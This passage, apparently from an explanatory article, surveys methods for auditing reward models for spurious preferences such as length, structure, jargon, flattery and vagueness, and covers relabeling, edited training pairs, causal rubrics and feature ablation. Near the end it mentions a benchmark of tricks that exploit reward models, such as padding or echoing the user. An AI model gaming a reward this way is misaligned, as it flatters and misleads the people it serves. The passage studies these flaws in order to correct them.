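| Does the prediction disappear among jokes that all have the mark, or all lack it? | Flagged both |

The shuffling test failed because it moved the mark away from the end of the joke. None of the tests flagged the two genuine criteria.

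The tests worked much less well on features that nobody had planted. They correctly flagged none of the 112 quality criteria, but they flagged only 6 of the 68 nuisance criteria (9%). The audit identified the other 62 using a language model, which judged whether each criterion measured the quality of the work or something about how the text had been collected, selected or presented.

The statistical tests are therefore useful for confirming a specific suspicion, but passing them is poor evidence that a feature is legitimate. The language model's judgments are also hard to validate. The model classified the planted criteria correctly, but the 68 natural ones have no independent answer key, because the audit's definition of quality determines which criteria count as a nuisance. For example, the audit treats a joke's overlap with familiar material as a nuisance, although many people would say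 originality is part of what makes a joke good.

Declaring too many features spurious can also discard information about quality. Spangher and colleagues trained a model to predict which short stories readers would upvote, then removed from its predictions everything associated with 70 nuisance variables. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.74. They point out that some of the lost accuracy may reflect real quality, since longer stories can also be better.

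These texts were written by people and judged in ordinary use, so the detection rates may not apply to AI responses, but the method is easy to transfer. An auditor could add a meaningless closing phrase to 55% of winning responses and 15% of losing ones, give it a flattering description, and see whether the audit catches it. Testing several artifacts of different strengths would be more informative, because a procedure that detects a 40-point difference may miss a 5-point one. The auditor should also include features that experts have shown to improve the responses, since a procedure that flags everything would catch every artifact.

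## Following a rater tendency into the reward model

If raters slightly favor longer responses, a reward model trained on their choices may copy this tendency, exaggerate it or lose it. It may also favor a feature that raters ignored, as in the earlier example where length was only a clue to accuracy. An auditor can tell these cases apart by comparing people's choices with the reward model's scores on the same edited pairs.

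### Comparing scores with votes

Comparing raters with a reward model is difficult because raters disagree with one another, while a reward model always gives the same text the same score. If 60% of raters chose the version with lists in every pair, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score that version 0.41 points higher in every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference to a 60% chance of being chosen.

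| What the reward model did | Raters choosing lists | Score lead for lists | Predicted chance that lists win | Pairs where lists score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the tendency | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 100% |
| Exaggerated it | 60% | 1.39 | 80% | 100% |
| Invented it | 50% | 0.41 | 60% | 100% |

The last column is the same in all three cases, so an auditor should compare the raters' win rate with the model's predicted probability. This works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, so the auditor should first check on ordinary human comparisons that, for example, responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time.

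Comparing the model with a majority vote has a similar problem. If three raters judge each pair and each has a 60% chance of choosing lists, the majority chooses lists in about 65% of pairs. The reward model that copied the raters perfectly would still disagree with the majority in the other 35%.

### Five features in the same edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double-rewrite method to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. They took the prompts for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. They generated prompts that expressed an opinion for flattery, such as one calling modern art lazy, and used questions about language-processing research for vagueness.

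People judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments for each pair. Four reward models scored the same pairs. All four had learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The comparison used two measures:

```
skew           = share of pairs in which the version with more of
                 the feature gets the higher score
miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the
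                 majority of raters favor different versions
```

Averaged over the five features, miscalibration was 39.4%. This is close to the 35% that a perfect copy would produce in the example above, so the average alone is weak evidence that the reward models had gone wrong. The results for individual features are more informative:

| Feature | Raters favored more of it | Reward models favored more of it |
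|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | somewhat less |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models seem to have copied the raters' tendency on structure. For length, the raters and the reward models fell on opposite sides of 50%, which the difference between scores and votes can't explain. The reward models didn't favor jargon overall, but they failed to pick up the raters' strong dislike of it. The two disagreed on jargon in more than 50% of pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected if their choices had been unrelated. The reward models also favored vague responses about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges did.

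Flattery shows why both measures are useful. The raters and the reward models favored it at similar rates but disagreed in 40.6% of pairs, so they must often have favored it in different pairs. Unlike the reward models, three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time. An auditor therefore can't use a prompted judge to find out what a reward model has learned, or use a reward model to find out what a prompted judge favors.

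### How much the human judgments can support

The human sample was small. After removing pairs without a clear majority, the percentages for length and jargon correspond to 30 of 89 pairs and 19 of 91. The 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 44% for length and 13% to 29% for jargon, so humans probably do differ from the reward models, but the size of each difference is uncertain.

The raters also disagreed a lot. The published agreement rates imply that all three made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, while three coin flips would match 25% of the time. Raters could answer "tie", which makes unanimity less likely, but a majority of three is still a poor guide to what most people would choose in such pairs. More raters per pair would help, because the aim is to learn which particular pairs the model gets wrong.

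The vagueness result has a different weakness. The questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They agreed with one another more than the paid raters did on any other feature, but they had designed the study and regarded a preference for vague answers as a flaw. Judgments from independent specialists would be more convincing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and the choices made by people and reward models. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs are opposite, so the models didn't just enlarge a small human tendency. The averages also combine features that people liked, such as structure, with ones they disliked, so an auditor should judge each feature separately.

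### Where the tendencies came from

To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models could have learned both tendencies from these imbalances.

The reward models' bias toward jargon looks large when compared with the judgments of people who saw the edited pairs, but not when compared with the models' own training labels, which slightly favored jargon. The training pairs differed in many other ways, so the labels may have favored jargon because answers that showed more knowledge used more of it. Skywork also combines several datasets, and not all of their labels record a person's choice.

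The imbalances therefore don't establish where the tendencies came from. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, so none could show what happens without the imbalance. Another possible source is the language model each reward model was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from different language models, with the source and amount of preference data held constant. Their values still differed systematically, in ways that matched the original language models. If a tendency comes from the language model, replacing the raters could leave it in place.

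### Relabeling the suspect comparisons

A stronger test is to change the training labels, retrain the reward model and see whether the tendency changes. Movva and colleagues did this with Arena comparisons in which an unsafe response had beaten a refusal. Swapping the labels of these comparisons raised a reward model's score on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 37 percentage points.

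If safety had not changed, that would have suggested that these labels weren't responsible. The model might have become worse at other tasks if the swapped labels had simply taught it to favor refusals everywhere, but its performance on the rest of the benchmark, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is good evidence that the labels affected the reward model. It doesn't show that voters disliked refusals as such, since the winning responses also differed in other ways.

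Swapping labels also does more than remove a tendency. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 comparisons between a refusal and an unsafe response, and the refusal wins only 600 of them (20%). An auditor selects 1,000 comparisons that the refusal lost. Deleting them leaves the refusal winning 600 of 2,000, or 30%. Swapping their labels makes it win 1,600 of 3,000, or 53%. The second change teaches the opposite preference, so a large improvement in safety doesn't show how much of the original problem those 1,000 labels caused. An auditor who wants to know that should train several versions:

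| Training data | What the version helps to show |
|---|---|
| Original labels | How strong the tendency is to begin with |
| Suspect comparisons deleted | How much those comparisons contributed |
| Suspect labels swapped | Whether opposite labels can reverse the tendency |
| The same number of random comparisons deleted or swapped | Whether any similar change to the data would have the same effect |

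Each version needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can look like effects of the data.

Relabeling can also show how much a tendency affects a leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What happens when labels become random

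Wu changed labels without regard to their content. Wu swapped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, with several runs of each. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller model and show how far its agreement with held-out, unaltered labels fell:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
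| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Accuracy hardly moves at first because random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If a response would win 80% of the time and a share s of the labels is swapped, its new win rate is:

```
new win rate = s + (1 − 2s) × 0.80

s = 0.1:  0.74
s = 0.3:  0.62
s = 0.5:  0.50
```

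The better response still wins more often than it loses until 50% of the labels are swapped. A model that learns these win rates will usually put the two responses in the right order, but with a smaller gap between their scores, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. In Wu's experiment, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one.

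The correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of swapped labels grew to 30%. If the model had only become less certain about everything, this correlation would probably have stayed the same or fallen. Wu attributes the rise to the model relying more on superficial features when the labels are less informative about quality. This is plausible because length is easy to detect, but Wu didn't vary length by itself. The correlation also covers responses to different prompts, and some prompts produce longer responses. Measuring whether the longer of two responses to the same prompt scored higher would be more relevant to training.

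At 50%, the labels contain no information about preferences, so raters can't have taught the model to favor length, yet the rank correlation between scores and lengths was 0.39. The ordinary correlation was only 0.15, which Wu attributes to the scores being compressed toward zero. But shrinking every score by the same proportion wouldn't change a correlation, so a few unusual scores or a curved relationship more likely explains the difference. An auditor who repeats this test should check whether longer responses score higher in every training run, because one set of random labels can favor length by chance.

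The corrupted reward models' scores were also misleading. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best from samples of increasing size. The model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its picks steadily higher scores as the samples grew, but the model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than responses chosen at random.

### Adding edited pairs to the training data

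A developer can add new pairs that penalize a feature instead of changing existing labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the preferred response as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and continued training the reward models on them.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The change varied a lot between features:

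| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are distinguishable from zero, and the researchers themselves supplied the human judgments for vagueness. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, hardly changed. A large drop would have suggested that the new pairs had made the models worse overall.

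The version with the feature always loses in the new pairs, so training on them lowers the reward model's scores for that feature, whatever people think of it. That helps when people dislike the feature. It makes less sense for structure, which raters favored in about 90% of the edited pairs and where the reward models already matched the raters. A safer approach would be to have people choose between the two versions of each response, then train on their choices. These labels would usually penalize jargon and reward structure.

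The comparison also has two problems. GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognize its style of rewriting. And Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a version on the same number of ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement could have come from additional training. Even without these problems, a successful correction wouldn't show where the tendency came from, because new training can suppress a tendency that the reward model inherited from its original language model.

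### Training on what should matter

A developer may not know which spurious features to penalize. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose Crome, a method that starts instead from the qualities a response should have. A language model lists qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy, and rewrites responses to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model then learns to score the better version higher.

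Improving a response often changes other things, such as its length, so these pairs could teach the reward model to favor those changes too. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels the two answers as equally good. For example, two answers about vaccines might appear under a question about tax returns. Neither answers the question, so the reward model can learn that a difference in length or style alone doesn't make one response better. But it might learn only that irrelevant answers tie, and continue to reward length when answers are relevant. Tests on reworded responses help rule this out.

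Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the data. These are the accuracies on RewardBench for one of the language models they used, in a version that compares both responses at once:

| Training method | Overall | Safety | Difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 77.5% | 63.6% |
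| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.3% |

Crome beat RRM on safety in all six comparisons, which covered three language models and two training formats, but did worse on difficult conversations in three of them. It also beat RRM on 21 of 23 tests that altered responses in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

The most informative comparison left out the pairs with unrelated questions. Without them, the reward model did worse on both RewardBench and the altered responses, which is some evidence that these pairs taught it to ignore superficial differences. But several other kinds of tied pair also helped, so the benefit isn't specific to unrelated questions.

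None of this shows what causes raters' choices. A language model chose the "causal" qualities, and the original preference labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that uses AI feedback. Crome assumes that true quality depends only on the chosen qualities and trains the reward model accordingly. If raters cared about something the language model left out, such as warmth, Crome might teach the reward model to ignore it. The auditor has to apply the criteria for spurious features separately.

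### A correction for length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used edited pairs to diagnose a preference for length before correcting it. They started with about 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the responses with the same content but a different length, and others with the same length but different content.

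For the diagnosis, they discarded the original labels and scored every pair with a reference reward model. They counted a flip when altering a response reversed which one scored higher. For example, response A might score higher than a shorter response B, but lower than B once A had been shortened without losing content. They classified a pair as biased if more than half of its altered versions caused flips, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

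This percentage describes the reference model's scores, not people's choices, and it covers only pairs in which the longer response had won. It also depends on the assumption that the edits preserved everything useful. A second model checked this, but nobody asked raters whether they would still choose the shortened version of A.

Kim and colleagues then trained a reward model on pairs that caused flips, with B as the winner over the shortened A. They also added pairs in which a good response beat a worse one of the same length. To test the result, they used Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response:

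| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred the shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench overall | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary conversations | 71.8% | 49.1% |

The large improvement in the first row only brings accuracy to the 50% that random guessing would score. The overall RewardBench scores are also close to guessing, and accuracy on ordinary conversations fell to about the same level. On this evidence alone, the reward model might have lost its preference for length by losing much of its ability to judge responses. A test on pairs in which people preferred the longer response would have helped to show what changed. If accuracy there fell as much as it rose on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, the correction would have replaced one error with another.

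The next experiment makes a complete loss of judgment less likely. Kim and colleagues trained assistants against the reward models and had an automated judge compare their answers with those of Llama 2:

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Corrected for length | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
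| ODIN, an earlier correction | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

A reward model that scored at random shouldn't have improved the assistant. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since ODIN's answers were slightly shorter and won far less often. The corrected reward model must therefore have rewarded something else the judge valued. Human comparisons of the two assistants' answers would show whether people agree with the judge.

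### Changing features inside the reward model

An auditor can also change the reward model's internal activity instead of the text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early example, decomposed the activity of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF into thousands of features, then removed one feature at a time and recalculated the score. This ablation avoids the off-target changes that come with rewriting text.

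Removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the score of the competing response, where the feature was inactive. Other features raised scores for flattering or polite phrases. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and removing the related features took away much of the gain.

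The reward model also penalized web addresses so heavily that an unrelated fact about Paris scored higher than a link. Removing the five most relevant features closed only part of this gap. The reward model may have stored the same tendency in other features, so a partial effect doesn't mean the auditor misidentified the cause.

A reader's comment suggests that the penalty came from the training data, where secure web links appeared only in the preferred response in 199 comparisons and only in the rejected one in 940. Responses with links therefore won about 17% of these comparisons. These labels could easily have taught the reward model to penalize links, but we can't tell from the counts why raters rejected the responses. Many of the links may have been fake, in which case raters were penalizing false information and the reward model learned to penalize links in general. To find out, an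 auditor would have to show people otherwise identical responses with a working link, a broken link and no link.

### Learning to explain the scores

He and colleagues tested RewardExplainer by adding and removing suspected features. It uses the results of those edits to train a model that explains scores, with explanations that pass both tests as good examples and plausible ones that fail as bad examples. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the trained explainer's suggestions still failed at least one test, so an auditor should test each one before relying on it.

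He and colleagues used the explanations to find six suspicious tendencies, such as rewarding padding or repeating the user's own words. They then added these features to rejected responses and retrained the reward models, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they also trained versions on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. These are the scores on a benchmark of tricks that exploit reward models:

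| Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

In each case, ordinary data produced at least 60% of the improvement. If it had produced all of the improvement, there would be no evidence that identifying the tendencies had helped. Without the comparison to ordinary data, He and colleagues would have credited the targeted pairs with more than twice their contribution.

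The explanations describe what changes a reward model's score, and no rater judged the edited responses. One of the six supposed tricks is adding a precise range of uncertainty to an answer. People might consider this an improvement when the range is accurate, so a developer who trained away the reward model's preference for it could make the model worse at recognizing good answers. A small experiment with human raters on each suspected tendency would be a sensible check before retraining.
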